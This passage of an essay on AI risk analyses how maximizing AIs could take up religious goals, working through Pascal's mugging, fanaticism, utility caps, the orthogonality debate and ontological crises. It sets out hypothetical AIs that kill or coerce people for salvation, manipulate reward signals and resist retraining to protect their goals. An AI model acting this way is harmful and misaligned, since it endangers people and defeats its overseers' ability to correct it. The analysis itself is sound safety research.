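EU(for) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

EU(against) = p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite

Any p above zero gives the same answer, whether a believer puts it at 50% or a near-atheist puts it at one in a trillion. The finite numbers don't matter either, so the pleasures and duties of this life don't affect the decision. Pascal was addressing a person who would enjoy the reward. For an AI, the values in the table come from its own utility function, and the top row is the plan to convert the world.

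Textbook decision theory doesn't allow the infinity in the table. Hájek and Jackson explain in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that the classical versions include a continuity axiom. If you prefer salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing, there must be some probability of salvation that you value exactly as much as the dollar. With an infinite reward there is no such probability, because you would prefer any chance of salvation above zero to the dollar. A designer could therefore forbid infinite utilities on good theoretical grounds.

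### The same result with finite numbers

Forbidding infinity doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that converting the world would cost a paperclip maximizer 10¹⁰ (ten billion) paperclips that it could otherwise have made. It gives a probability of 0.0005 to a hypothesis on which it will receive R paperclips for succeeding. Conversion has the higher expected utility when

0.0005 × R > 10¹⁰, or R > 2 × 10¹³.

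Any promise above twenty trillion paperclips is enough. If the promise is 10¹⁵ paperclips, the expected reward is fifty times what the AI would give up, even though the AI is 99.95% sure it will get nothing. An AI a thousand times more sceptical would need a promise a thousand times larger, but whoever makes the promise can make it as large as they like.

Hájek and Jackson point out that, for people, a finite reward can outweigh other considerations just as an infinite one would. Pascal's audience is finite, so some member of it gives God the lowest positive probability, and a large enough finite reward will persuade even that person.

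A sceptical AI could defend itself against growing promises by holding that a promise ten times as large is at least ten times less likely to be true, so enlarging the promise never raises the expected reward. This works well against a salesman who makes up the figure on the spot, but less well against an established religion, which has taught the same eternal reward for centuries and didn't enlarge it to win over an AI.

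Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" and told an early version of the story. In Bostrom's later version, which Hájek and Jackson retell, a mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley and offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life, by magic, in return for his wallet. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in 10 quadrillion. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. Hájek and Jackson add that Pascal needn't wait for a mugger. Any stranger in a stadium has some tiny chance of being able to do the same magic, so by this reasoning he should go up to people and give his money away.

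An AI that reasoned like this would be easy to exploit. A sect that wanted its help would only need to describe a large enough reward and make the AI slightly less sure that the description was false. The sect would not have to change the AI's code.

### From salvation to killing

The same arithmetic can recommend killing people for their own good. Suppose an AI that maximises human wellbeing gives probability p to a theology on which a baptised believer who dies today certainly goes to heaven. If she lives on, she has a chance q of losing her faith, and heaven with it. Let S be the value of heaven to her and L the value of the rest of her life on Earth. Killing her now raises her expected share of heaven by p × q × S and costs her L, so the AI prefers to kill her if

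p × q × S > L.

With p at 0.0005 and q at 10%, heaven has to be worth more than 20,000 times the rest of her life. If she has 40 happy years ahead of her, more than 800,000 equally happy years in heaven would be enough, and according to the doctrine, heaven lasts forever. If the AI treats S as infinite, any p and q above zero are enough. Nobody has told this AI to care about religion, and the theology is almost certainly false.

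The conclusion depends heavily on the theology. An unbeliever might still convert, so the AI has a reason to keep her alive until her baptism. If everyone goes to heaven in the end, q is zero and killing gains nothing. An AI that counted people not yet born would also have a reason to spare enough believers to have children.

Religions that promise heaven generally forbid murder, but this AI's calculation includes their rewards and not their commandments. A believer would say that it has misunderstood the faith. The sin would belong to the AI as the killer, and an AI that counts only human wellbeing gives no weight to its own damnation. Fear of a higher power would therefore restrain it only if it cared what happened to itself or expected God to punish people for its crime. A commandment would stop it only as a constraint on its own actions.

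### Rival gods

Critics have long replied to Pascal that his argument works equally well for other religions. The French philosopher Denis Diderot wrote that an imam could reason in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's list of groups that might have the one path to salvation, which includes Anabaptists, Mormons, Sunni Muslims and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. Gods are also easy to invent. For every real number, there could be a god who likes contemplating that number more than anything else. If all these gods offer infinite rewards, the wager gives no reason to choose one over another.

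The usual answer is to break the tie by probability. The philosopher Eric Sampson compares two lottery tickets, one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of infinite bliss and one with a 1 in 3 chance. Both have infinite expected value, but nobody would be indifferent between them. Sampson, who is writing about charity rather than AI, argues that people who give money to prevent unlikely catastrophes should also give some to save people from hell, and that they should divide it among religions in proportion to their probabilities. A maximizer would instead put everything into the most promising religion, unless that religion offered diminishing returns.

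The most promising religion may not be the most probable. The philosopher Alexander Pruss works through an example using number systems that contain infinite quantities of different sizes, so that he can compare them by ordinary arithmetic. He gives Christianity and Islam a probability of 0.1 each and atheism 0.8, writes X for the value of heaven and −Y for the value of hell, and fills in made-up chances of salvation for each combination of belief and truth. If Islam is true, for instance, a practising Christian has a 70% chance of heaven, whereas a practising Muslim has only a 60% chance if Christianity is true. Leaving out the finite terms, the expected payoffs are:

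| Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Practise Christianity | 0.16X − 0.04Y |
| Practise Islam | 0.15X − 0.05Y |
| No religion | 0.08X − 0.12Y |

Christianity wins in this example because Pruss assumes that Christians fare better if Islam is true than Muslims do if Christianity is true. He notes that, in general, the wager favours exclusivist religions over inclusive ones. If a religion saves most outsiders anyway, joining it adds little to one's chance of salvation.

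Worryingly, an AI with the power to convert people could end up spreading the creed it thinks is less likely to be true. Suppose it gives a tolerant creed a 30% chance of being true, and that creed teaches that 90% of members and 85% of outsiders reach heaven. Converting someone to it raises her chance of heaven by 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 percentage points. A harsh creed has only a 5% chance of being true, but it teaches that 90% of members and 10% of outsiders are saved. Converting her to that creed adds 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 points. If the heavens and hells are equally extreme, and each creed gives members of the other the same chance of heaven as any other outsider, the AI spreads the harsh creed, though it thinks that creed is six times less likely to be true. Rival gods therefore don't defeat the argument, but they make its result depend on small differences between theologies, which nobody knows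 how to estimate well.

### The opposite hypothesis

A god might also punish exactly the people who wager for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions the philosopher Michael Martin's version of this god, a "perverse master" who rewards people who don't wager for him. If the AI thinks this god is as likely as the ordinary one, the two rewards cancel out.

In the thread under *Could an AI be Religious?*, a commenter argued that Catholicism is less probable than simpler stories with an infinite payoff because it makes so many detailed claims. The writer replied that the AI can't use simplicity to choose here, because "converting everyone brings an infinite reward" is no more complex than "not converting everyone brings an infinite reward". It needs some evidence instead. The writer thinks the existence of religions is imperfect evidence that the actions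 they recommend are slightly more likely to pay off than the opposite actions.

The two opposing hypotheses cancel completely only if the AI considers them equally likely. In the finite example, suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.0005 to the hypothesis that conversion earns R paperclips and 0.0004999 to the hypothesis that refraining earns them. The difference is one in ten million, but conversion still yields more expected paperclips once R is above 10¹⁷.

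The strength of this reply depends on the AI's goal. Millions of people over many centuries have testified that faith leads to eternal happiness. An AI that cares about happiness might reasonably treat that as weak evidence, and it has encountered almost no testimony for the opposite. But none of this testimony concerns paperclips. A God who rewards faith with paperclips seems about as likely as one who withholds them, so a paperclip maximizer could face a near tie.

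The commenter was right, though, that religion is not the only possible source of infinite value. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) describes a wager that involves no god. A donor can save one life for certain by paying for malaria nets, or can fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that should be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many blissful lives. An AI that chases infinite wellbeing might decide that this research is a better bet than baptism and build laboratories instead of churches, but it would neglect ordinary people just as badly.

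### When every action has infinite value

Hájek has argued that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if all his premises are true. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as wagering outright. So does wagering only if your lottery ticket wins. If you ignore the question and go out for a hamburger, there is some chance you will end up wagering for God anyway, so that choice has infinite expected utility too.

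A paperclip maximizer would face the same difficulty. While it bends wire, there is some chance that it will later change its plans and convert the world, so bending wire has infinite expected utility, just as preaching does. So does every other action, which means expected utility can no longer rank them. Adding an infinitely bad hell makes the problem worse, because an action that could lead to either heaven or hell has an expected utility of infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

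The philosopher Bradley Monton replies that a person whose coin lands tails has the same reason to toss again as she did before, so she will eventually get heads. This reply doesn't work for every strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which she rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, and her chance of ever wagering for God is only one half. A simpler solution is to prefer whichever action makes the infinite reward most probable, as in Sampson's lottery. With this rule the AI would go back to converting the world, but the rule isn't part of expected utility theory, so a designer would have to add it.

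An AI that followed the unrepaired theory wouldn't be safe either. All its options would tie, so its behaviour would depend on how its software broke ties. Doubting Pascal's premises wouldn't help, because even a tiny probability that they are all true brings the infinities back, a problem Hájek calls "Pascal's Revenge".

The objection doesn't apply when the reward is finite. If the reward is 10¹⁵ paperclips, tossing a coin to decide whether to convert halves the expected reward, and bending wire leaves almost none of it, so the AI can rank its options and conversion comes first. Although Hájek's argument shows that the calculation fails when the reward is infinite, it doesn't show that a maximizer would ignore a very large finite promise.

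### Putting a ceiling on utility

A designer could instead cap the utility of any outcome. If utility runs from 0 to 1, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.0005 can add at most 0.0005 to a plan's expected utility, however large the reward would be.

For example, let the AI's utility be

U(n) = n / (n + 10¹²),

where n is the number of paperclips that ever exist. Utility rises towards 1 but never reaches it. An AI on course to make nine trillion paperclips has a utility of 0.9. Even an infinite reward could add only the missing 0.1, and at a probability of 0.0005 this is worth about 0.00005. Giving up ten billion paperclips to convert the world would cost about 0.0001. The AI declines, however large the promise.

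The ceiling makes the AI harder to persuade, but a large enough promise would still persuade it if converting people meant giving up fewer than five billion paperclips. An AI that could convert people with little effort, perhaps by adding a few lines to messages it was already sending, might well do so. A low enough ceiling on the value of heaven would also remove the argument for killing the baptised believer. If heaven could count for at most a thousand times the rest of her life, the expected gain from killing her would be a twentieth of the loss. But a ceiling gives no protection against an AI whose only goal is religious, since it has nothing to weigh against that goal and would make the same choices even if its credence were low.

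There must also be a floor, because a threat of hell can dominate a calculation as easily as a promise of heaven. The floor is harder to defend. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find a limit on badness particularly implausible, because additional years of a bad life don't seem to get any less bad.

Another approach is to round small probabilities down to zero. But 0.0005, or one in 2,000, isn't very small. Sampson lists an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the chance that a supervolcano will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, so an AI that ignored Catholicism as too improbable would have to ignore the volcano too. A designer could also single out religious claims and give them a probability of exactly zero. Zero times infinity is zero, so the wager would have no effect. But Hájek and Jackson point out that such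 certainty looks dogmatic, and an AI that updated its beliefs by the standard rules of probability could never raise that probability, whatever evidence it saw.

### What it costs to reject fanaticism

Decision theorists call the principle behind these examples fanaticism. Wilkinson defines it as the claim that, for any finite value v and any probability above zero, however tiny, some finite value V is large enough that getting V with that probability is better than getting v for certain. Many people think the principle is absurd, and a ceiling on utility is one way to reject it, but Wilkinson argues that rejecting it is worse than accepting it.

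Part of the case comes from a story by Beckstead and Thomas. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He keeps offering new exchanges, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by a tenth of a percent. Each exchange seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

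Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory about such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. It is reckless if it ranks the last ticket above the first. It is timid if, at some point, it ranks avoiding a tiny increase in risk above an enormous gain. It is non-transitive if it ranks each ticket above the one before but doesn't rank the last above the first. An AI that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when the value of finite payoffs has no upper limit, and timid otherwise.

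Timidity leads to some strange decisions. Beckstead and Thomas point out that events in remote parts of space and time, which nobody can now affect, may change which action is best. For example, the paperclip maximizer with a ceiling refused to give up ten billion paperclips to convert the world. Suppose it now learns that a vanished civilisation made a hundred trillion paperclips in a distant galaxy. The discovery changes nothing about religion or about what the AI can do. But the AI's total is now much closer to the ceiling, where further paperclips hardly matter. The most it would give up for the same religious gamble rises from five billion paperclips to 55 billion, so it starts converting people.

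Wilkinson makes the same objection using events in ancient Egypt, and adds others. Someone who rejects fanaticism must either let absurdly small differences in probability decide between gambles or sometimes reverse her ranking of two gambles when every value in both is multiplied by the same number. In many cases, she must also reject a ranking that she already knows she would accept if she learned more. Wilkinson finds fanaticism highly plausible by comparison.

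Philosophers haven't settled the matter. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines the arguments about remote events and Wilkinson's related argument about learning more. According to Hájek and Jackson, Russell thinks the general situation is "unstable", with plausible principles on both sides. Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness conflicts with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and that a reckless theory must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good.

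These philosophers want to know which gambles are really better, but a designer doesn't need a full answer. An AI that sometimes turns down a very good gamble, or lets paperclips made long ago affect its choices, is a much smaller problem than one that will sacrifice everybody for a 0.05% chance of heaven. So the case for capping an AI's utility is stronger than the case for thinking that value itself has a limit.

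But the ceiling may be hard to keep if the AI is supposed to work out for itself what is valuable. A popular proposal is that an agent unsure which theory of value is correct should weight each theory by its probability and maximise expected utility across them. Beckstead and Thomas argue that under this approach, an agent with any credence in a reckless theory must itself be reckless. An AI that was 99% sure that value has a limit could still act on the other 1%, and the promise of heaven would again outweigh everything else.

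## Whether a more intelligent agent would give the goal up

People sometimes give up religious goals after thinking about them. Some decide that what their church asks of them is wrong, and others stop believing in heaven. A superintelligence would know more and reason better than any of them, so one might expect it to drop the goal of saving souls before it did much harm.

### Would it see that the goal is wrong?

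In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for AI danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, like ours but greater. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. Müller and Cannon think that each claim is true in its own sense, but that the argument is invalid because it switches between the two senses.

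General intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide to lose, because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. She may also stop playing if something more important comes up. A chess program processes only what is on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account that its electricity supply and its opponent's state of mind also affect its chances of winning.

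The same dilemma applies to the baptism maximizer. If it can think only about sermons and mission schedules, it will never think of seizing the food supply. If it can also think about food supplies, governments and its own off switch, it can look well beyond its task, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why it shouldn't also ask whether baptisms are worth such measures. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Writers on AI risk readily suppose that such a machine would think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that it would realise some things matter more than winning at Go.

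Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them, and some of them expect a superintelligence to find out which. The baptism maximizer would need advanced mathematics to outmanoeuvre governments, and mathematical truths, like moral ones, can't be seen or touched. If it can work out mathematical truths, these realists argue, it can also work out that terrorising people is wrong. Humans seem to offer a precedent, since evolution shaped us to have children, yet we have reasoned our way to moral views that don't help us reproduce.

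The comparison with mathematics is weak, though. A good reasoner can in principle catch a false theorem because it contradicts things she already accepts, but a cruel morality may contain no contradiction. An AI that kept making its views more consistent could arrive at a consistent theology of forced baptism and find nothing left to correct.

### Judging a goal by that same goal

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the case for AI danger needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because people can and a superintelligence would outdo us at almost everything. He thinks it might do so fairly often, though he considers this an open question. But he doubts this reflection would change much. To decide whether another goal is better, the AI needs a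 standard for judging goals, and while it deliberates, that standard is the goal it already has.

Goal-content integrity would lead the baptism maximizer to resist retraining no matter how well it understood the case for changing its goal. If a missionary asked it to protect freedom of conscience instead, it could write an excellent essay about it and still decline, because the switch would mean fewer baptisms.

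Knowing a moral fact is therefore different from acting on it. Häggström imagines a Go-playing superintelligence that easily works out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments. Its goal is to win at Go, so the discovery gives it no reason to stop.

An AI that tried to minimize violations of the Commandments over all time wouldn't be safe either. Killing eight billion people would break the commandment against murder eight billion times. But if each of those people would otherwise have told two more lies about a neighbour, killing them would prevent sixteen billion violations and so halve the total.

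The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't look beyond its narrow goal and see that preserving ecosystems is a better one. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along, rather than simply making paperclips. Likewise, an AI that gave up baptisms on moral grounds must already have cared about doing right.

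Häggström allows for exceptions in which the AI changes its goal because doing so serves that goal. A stronger AI might threaten to close every church on Earth unless the baptism maximizer adopted ecosystem preservation as its new goal, and promise to have ten billion people baptised if it did. The maximizer would calculate that switching leads to more baptisms and rewrite itself. This would free people from its missionary work, but the change would not come from moral insight.

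People sometimes change their deepest commitments for no such reason, and Müller and Cannon count this in their favour. Häggström reads it as a sign of confusion, because people lack clear insight into their own final goals, if they have any, so they try out different ones and are easily influenced by others. He compares a superintelligence with a fixed goal to a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose, and whose single-mindedness doesn't show that he is stupid.

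Armstrong also argues against the idea that all superintelligences would end up with the same goals. His example is an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only gives accurate answers to questions. A sect could connect it to an ordinary AI built to maximize baptisms. The ordinary AI would use the Oracle to predict the result of each possible action, then take the one that led to the most baptisms. The combined system would be superintelligent and would still pursue baptisms. Anyone who thinks that intelligence always improves goals must therefore say that nobody could build such an Oracle, or that it would stop working once somebody with bad aims began to consult it. Armstrong adds that a designer who expected an AI's goals to drift towards morality, and didn't want them to, would use every available trick to prevent it.

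### What the moral realist needs

Häggström concedes that his reasoning would fail if three philosophical claims were all true: that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it (which he calls moral cognitivism), and that any such agent that discovered it would act on it (moral internalism). He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable goal such as making paperclips, which the Tall Order would rule out.

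Each of the three claims is controversial among philosophers. If someone gives the first a 50% chance, the second a 50% chance if the first is true, and the third a 50% chance if both are true, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. Häggström is sceptical that they all are and gives no figure, but he points out that any probability below 100% leaves some risk from an AI with a bad goal.

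Philosophers disagree about internalism in particular. Müller and Cannon cite Kant, who held that more rational agents have better moral insight and are more motivated to act on it, and Hume, who denied this. They accept that an AI might see that its goal was wrong and have no motivation to change it, but they think anyone who relies on this possibility has to defend it. They also doubt whether an AI with no motivation at all would be dangerous. That doubt doesn't apply to the baptism maximizer, which is strongly motivated to pursue its goal.

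Even if the Tall Order is true, the result depends on what the true morality requires. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that only pleasure and suffering matter morally. A superintelligence that acted on this view would have strong reasons to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Similarly, if some religion is true and the salvation of souls matters more than anything else, moral insight would strengthen a religious maximizer's commitment and could turn a secular AI into a missionary. A realist who expects insight to make the AI give up its goal is assuming that the religion is false, or that it gives much more weight to free consent than the maximizer does.

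### An AI that has to learn its goal

Petersen's argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) is more promising because it doesn't require the AI to abandon a settled goal. He starts from the fact that nobody can program a complicated goal in full. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too flimsy to hold paper. "Save souls" leaves far more open. The designers would have to say whether a man who repents at gunpoint, a baby, or a person in a computer simulation is saved, and they would never finish the list. So the AI has to learn the rest of its goal itself.

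Petersen argues that an AI could learn its final goal by using coherence as the standard of correctness. The AI would look for a specification of the goal that fits with its other aims and with everything it believes, and revise whichever part fits worst. Any standard the AI learns by would seem to be its real final goal, which would make learning a final goal impossible. Petersen thinks coherence avoids this problem because it is substantial enough to guide the AI's reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

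Petersen then argues that this search would lead to ethics. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and a separate descendant that carries on its goals. An AI that expects its descendants to continue its project should also see itself as continuing the project of the people who built it. Those people are connected to others, so the AI ends up trying to make sense of everyone's goals together. Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

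The argument is attractive in the case of the baptism register. An AI that was still working out what the missionary society meant would consider why anyone would want names in a register, and would soon see that eight billion forged entries were no use to the society. It would probably reject coercion too, because it would have to take into account the wishes of people who didn't want to be baptized.

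But an AI that believed God had created the human race would have to count God among the beings whose project it was continuing, and it might give God's supposed intentions more weight than everyone else's. Petersen also acknowledges an objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who thinks a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. It seems no harder to imagine an inquisitor whose goals were just as coherent.

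Petersen makes an exception for simple goals that an AI doesn't need to learn, and says that "we would still be in serious trouble" if such a goal could produce a superintelligence. Maximizing the number of entries in a database is about as simple as a goal can be. His argument is therefore weaker for an AI with a crude count as its goal than for one with the vague, lofty aim of saving souls. Designers are more likely to choose the count because it is easy to measure. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

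On Petersen's account, an AI that seeks coherence also can't keep wanting to make paperclips out of phlebotinum, an imaginary substance, once it believes phlebotinum doesn't exist. Similarly, such an AI with the goal of saving souls would have to revise that goal if it came to believe there were no souls.

### When the goal refers to nothing

An agent goes through an ontological crisis when it learns that the things its goal refers to don't exist in the way it had supposed. A wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an AI whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. When the AI adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it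 no longer has a way to score anything.

A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the AI's own inputs. An AI that wanted a reward signal each time a priest reported a conversion would never have a crisis about heaven, because it would keep receiving the signals whatever it came to believe. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about changes in the world, and the AI might find ways to manipulate the signal.

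He proposes to translate the goal instead. Call the AI's old model of the world O₀ and the new one O₁. The utility function U gives scores only to states of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map, φ, that matches each state of the new model with one or more states of the old one and attaches a probability to each match. The AI can then score a new state s by averaging:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U(t)

Here t ranges over the old states, and φ(t | s) is the probability that s matches t.

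With a good map, the AI can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back to get a correct prediction in the new model. The same works in the other direction, and the two models predict the same observations. De Blanc adds up a map's errors, using a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and a program searches for the map with the smallest total.

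He tested the method on an AI whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The AI believes the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one and divided the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares. The translated goal is to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, which is what most people would expect.

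### Translating "souls in heaven"

The method gives a much stranger answer for heaven. In a simple version, the AI's old model has four possible states for each person: living and unbaptised, living and baptised, in heaven, or in hell. The AI can baptise a living person or wait for her to die. The baptised go to heaven and everybody else goes to hell, but the AI can't observe what happens after death, so heaven and hell look the same to it. The new model has no afterlife, so baptised and unbaptised people both simply end up dead.

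The living states keep their obvious matches. Let a be the probability with which "dead" matches "in heaven", so that it matches "in hell" with probability 1 − a. Counting both actions, three of the old model's transitions end in heaven and three end in hell, so the total error is

−3 log a − 3 log(1 − a),

which is smallest when a is one half. By this method, a dead person is half in heaven and half in hell. If heaven scores 1 and living people score 0, the translated values depend on the score for hell.

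| State in the new model | Match in the old model | Value if hell scores 0 | Value if hell scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living, unbaptised | Living, unbaptised | 0 | 0 |
| Living, baptised | Living, baptised | 0 | 0 |
| Dead | Half heaven, half hell | 0.5 | 0 |

If hell is worth 0, the AI values every corpse at half a saved soul. It no longer has a reason to baptise anyone, and it has a strong reason to kill everyone. If hell is worth −1, all the states score zero and the AI has no preference. No believer would accept either result as a translation of the original goal.

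De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, says that it applies only to a certain class of models and would take too much computation for large ones, and hopes that others will find something better. The corridor is also an easy case, because the right-hand end still exists after the discovery.

*Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, a wiki that covers AI alignment, proposes a general principle instead of an algorithm. The principle is that, by default, if one thing turns out to consist of another, we should feel about the second as we felt about the first. For example, someone who values warmth for its own sake might learn that heat is just the disordered motion of particles. She could conclude that the universe contains no real heat and despair, but Arbital recommends that she accept the moving particles as heat and go on valuing it.

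This principle can rescue part of the goal. If the soul turned out to be a pattern of activity in the brain, the AI could value the pattern. But the principle can't rescue heaven if there is no afterlife, because heaven, unlike heat, would then not correspond to anything real. Arbital describes a similar case, in which someone believes that "good" means "what God wants" and then finds that there is no God. She could mourn the loss forever, or find the nearest thing to a God and obey that instead. She could also build a new morality from the feelings she had before she adopted the theory, such as sympathy for other people. Arbital favors the last option but describes all of them as consistent on their own terms, so she couldn't settle the choice by becoming more intelligent.

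A person who loses her faith usually has such feelings to fall back on, but a religious maximizer might not. Arbital also describes hypothetical aliens whose basic emotions, and not just their theories, lead them to obey a Hive Queen who they believe knows everything. If they discover that she doesn't, they have no earlier stage to return to, and they may have to obey a less impressive queen or try to build a better one. An AI whose only goal is souls in heaven is in the same position. If it looked for the nearest substitute for heaven, it might build one, perhaps by running simulations of blissful, obedient people.

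The AI might also never properly translate its goal into its new picture of the world, as people often fail to do. *Ontological crisis in humans*, another LessWrong piece, suggests that when we learn modern physics, we keep our everyday picture of the world and our old values, and just add some rules for when to consult the physics. Many people likewise talk about souls in some settings and neurons in others. An AI built this way could understand neuroscience perfectly and still score its plans by the old model. According to LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, the worst case for humanity is an AI that keeps using its old goals after its picture of the world has changed.

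### Void, proxy or gamble

If the AI becomes certain that there is no heaven and finds no substitute, every outcome has a utility of zero, so it has no reason to seek power, resist shutdown or do anything else. Gillis argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises* that minds with goals that don't map onto the physics of our universe "will simply not function" and certainly won't achieve their aims. If that is right, many religious maximizers would be harmless.

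The AI may instead end up pursuing a proxy for the goal. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes the difficulty of telling an AI to make diamonds. The designers may not know what diamonds are fundamentally made of, and even if they do, they may not know how to find diamonds in the AI's model of the world. Both difficulties apply to souls. Designers might try to get round them by showing the AI many examples of saved people, but those examples would be people who had been baptised and professed the faith. If the AI came to value baptism and professions of faith for themselves, it could become a convinced atheist and still baptise just as many people, because baptisms take place whether or not there is a heaven.

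An AI can also keep the goal while thinking that heaven probably doesn't exist. Gillis's argument applies to an AI that is sure about its physics, or at least acts as if it were. De Blanc expects a practical agent to assign probabilities to many models, with the programmers' utility function translated into each of them. If the translation gives zero utility to everything in the models without a heaven, the AI will base its decisions entirely on the models that have one, however improbable it thinks they are.

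### One chance in a million

Let q be the AI's probability that heaven exists, and let V(a) be the number of souls it expects action a to bring to heaven if heaven does exist. If there is no heaven, every action scores zero. The expected utility of the action is therefore

EU(a) = q × V(a) + (1 − q) × 0 = q × V(a)

The AI prefers action a to action b when q × V(a) is greater than q × V(b). If q is above zero, it cancels out, so the AI prefers a whenever V(a) is greater than V(b).

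For example, suppose honest teaching would bring one million people to heaven. Coercion would baptise a hundred million, and the AI expects 3% of them to develop a sincere faith later, so it expects coercion to save three million.

| Probability of heaven (q) | Expected souls from teaching | Expected souls from coercion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 2,700,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 3 |

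Coercion is three times better in every row. An AI that is 90% sure of heaven and one that gives it a one-in-a-million chance would do the same things with the same determination, even though the second is an unbeliever by any ordinary standard.

This AI will act on a remote possibility without an infinite or even very large reward, because it gives up nothing it values by doing so. It places no value on health, freedom or happiness, whether or not there is a heaven. The paperclip maximizer needed the promise of a huge reward before it would convert the world, because missionary work meant making fewer paperclips.

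Argument and evidence would be nearly useless against it. A piece of evidence that is ten times more likely if there is no heaven makes the odds of heaven ten times smaller. After a hundred independent pieces of such evidence, the odds are 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller but still not zero, so the AI carries on as before. It would even refuse a perfect test of whether heaven exists if using it meant losing a single soul, because a positive result would leave its plan unchanged and a negative result would make all plans worth the same.

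The result depends on V staying the same while q changes, but sometimes V changes too. Suppose the AI gives a 30% chance to a creed on which baptism saves people and a 10% chance to another on which feeding the poor does. It could save one million souls by baptism if the first creed is true, or two million by feeding the poor if the second is. Baptism has an expected value of 300,000 souls and feeding the poor has 200,000, so the AI baptises. Then historians show that the first creed's founding documents are probably forgeries, and the AI lowers that creed's probability to 3%. The expected value of baptism falls to 30,000, so the AI switches to feeding the poor. If evidence against all religion had instead made both creeds a thousand times less likely, the AI would have kept baptising, because baptism would still have had the higher expected value.

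### A second goal brings doubt back

The AI must also have only one goal. Suppose its designers add a secular goal, so that it gets 1,000 units of utility for each soul in heaven and one unit for each year of healthy life on Earth. It can fund a mission that would save a million souls if heaven exists, or hospitals that would certainly provide ten million years of healthy life. If q is the probability that heaven exists, the mission has an expected utility of q × 1 billion, and the hospitals have an expected utility of 10 million.

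| Probability of heaven (q) | Mission | Hospitals | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Mission |
| 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Either |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | Hospitals |

Now the AI's doubts affect what it does. If it thinks the chance that heaven exists is below 1%, it builds hospitals. Testing whether heaven exists could also be worth spending resources on. A more intelligent AI with better-founded beliefs would make better choices, which wasn't true when the AI had only one goal.

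How much the second goal helps depends on its weight. If a soul were worth a hundred million units instead of a thousand, the AI would prefer the mission at any probability above one in ten million, so it would switch to the mission in the row for one in a million. A secular goal that only broke ties would have no effect, because there are no ties until q reaches zero.

### Which agents would change course

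The paperclip maximizer that converts people for a promised reward is the easiest to correct. If converting people means making 10¹⁰ fewer paperclips and the promised reward is 10¹⁵ paperclips, it will stop once it assigns the promise a probability below 1 in 100,000. A moral argument wouldn't affect it unless the Tall Order is true.

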